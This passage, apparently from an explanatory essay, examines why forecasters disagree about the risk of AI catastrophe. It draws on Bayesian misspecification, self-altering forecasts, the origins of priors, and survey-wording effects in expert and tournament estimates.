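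*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) describes the favored hypotheses as those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the measure D that the institute used to rank cruxes. In the example, D is 0.044 for the 10% theory and 0.092 for the 40% theory, so the 10% theory is favored.

Beliefs can fail to settle when two theories are equally far from the truth. For example, someone might think a fair coin must land heads either 30% or 70% of the time. Her log-odds would rise or fall by 0.85 with each toss and never converge. After 100 tosses she would probably be more than 99% sure of one wrong theory, and many tosses later she might be just as sure of the other.

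The forecaster with the 10% theory could have noticed that neither of her theories fits the data well. If the 10% theory were right, the chance of 20 or more failures in 100 would be only about 0.2%, and the 40% theory fits even worse. But Bayes' rule only compares her theories with each other, so she would need a separate check to notice this. For AI catastrophe, she doesn't have 100 similar cases to check against.

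Forecasters can keep some probability for "something I haven't thought of" as a precaution, but updating it is difficult because nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence is under an unstated theory. A forecaster who reserves 20% for the unknown has to decide by judgment whether a new finding should make that 15% or 30%.

Researchers call a setting non-realizable when the truth isn't among the hypotheses a learner considers. One approach to such settings, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions. This lets a forecaster be less precise about what she doesn't understand, but it doesn't specify how two people with different sets should settle a disagreement.

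### Forecasts that change the risk

In most of the models, forecasts don't affect the events they predict, but a forecast of AI catastrophe may lead people to prevent it. Suppose a government will fund a safety program if the official forecast is above 10%, and the program would cut the risk from 20% to 4%. Any official forecast above 10% would lower the risk to 4%, and any other would leave it at 20%, so no official forecast could be correct.

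A more gradual response would solve this. If each percentage point in the official estimate led to precautions that cut the risk by half a point, the forecasters could publish 13.3% and be right. But they would need to know how the government would react. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the technology could give different numbers because they disagreed about politics. Some of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates because they expected a government response.

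It also makes a good outcome even harder to interpret. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group could say its warnings worked, and the skeptics could say the warnings were never needed.

Acting on a forecast also affects what people learn. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study a person who acts, observes the consequences and updates using a model that may be wrong. They note that the person doesn't always settle on one action. Their learner is a single person, but a government has a related problem. If it bans a type of AI system it believes is dangerous, it may never find out whether it was right.

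### Where the priors came from

Van den Steen's model takes different priors as given and works out what follows. A single forecast is difficult to use against it, because some prior will justify almost any number. A skeptic at 0.1% who accepts that all the evidence so far has a combined likelihood ratio of 100 must have started at about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. We can ask him whether that was a sensible starting point for a new technology, but we can't use the model to judge his answer.

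In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Evidence about AI can't easily explain this pattern, so these starting points may reflect a general view of how well humanity handles danger, or just a habit of giving larger numbers.

A commenter on the announcement suggested giving participants a personality test, on the theory that people who are more anxious or more open to unusual ideas give higher estimates. If personality predicted their forecasts, Hanson's argument would give both sides a reason to trust their starting points less.

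### Do the numbers measure beliefs?

All of these tests assume that a stated probability is close to what the person believes. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, small changes in a question produced large changes in the answers. Researchers who named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed dates implied 34 years.

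Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Some respondents may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Also, only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

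The questions about extinction had a similar problem. When asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents, chosen at random, gave a median of 10% when asked about such an outcome caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second figure should not be higher. The change of wording moved the median by 0.75 in log-odds, while eight weeks of debate moved the median concerned participant by 0.29.

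Estimates of tiny probabilities are the least stable. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when they were asked for odds. These estimates differ by almost 14 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. The examples shown with the question also changed, so either they or the format could explain the difference. People who had just read about the chance of being struck by lightning may have picked a number of similar size.

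One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Researchers could settle this by asking superforecasters and AI experts the same question in both formats.

Simply asking about a remote danger may also change the answer. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give such events too much weight when asked to consider them. A skeptic who spent 80 hours discussing extinction might therefore raise his estimate a little without having learned anything.

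Some forecasters may also be reporting the views of the people around them. Suppose a researcher's own reading of the evidence suggests 5%, but she says 25% because most of her colleagues do. Deferring to them can be sensible, since they may know things that she doesn't, but her forecast no longer shows how she interprets the evidence. It will stay at 25% until her colleagues change their minds and then jump, so she will seem to ignore new findings and then to overreact. If most members of a group do this, 11 forecasts may contain only two or three independent opinions.

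Loyalty could have the same effect. One participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. Researchers could get some idea of how common this is by privately asking each forecaster for two forecasts, one based on her own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.
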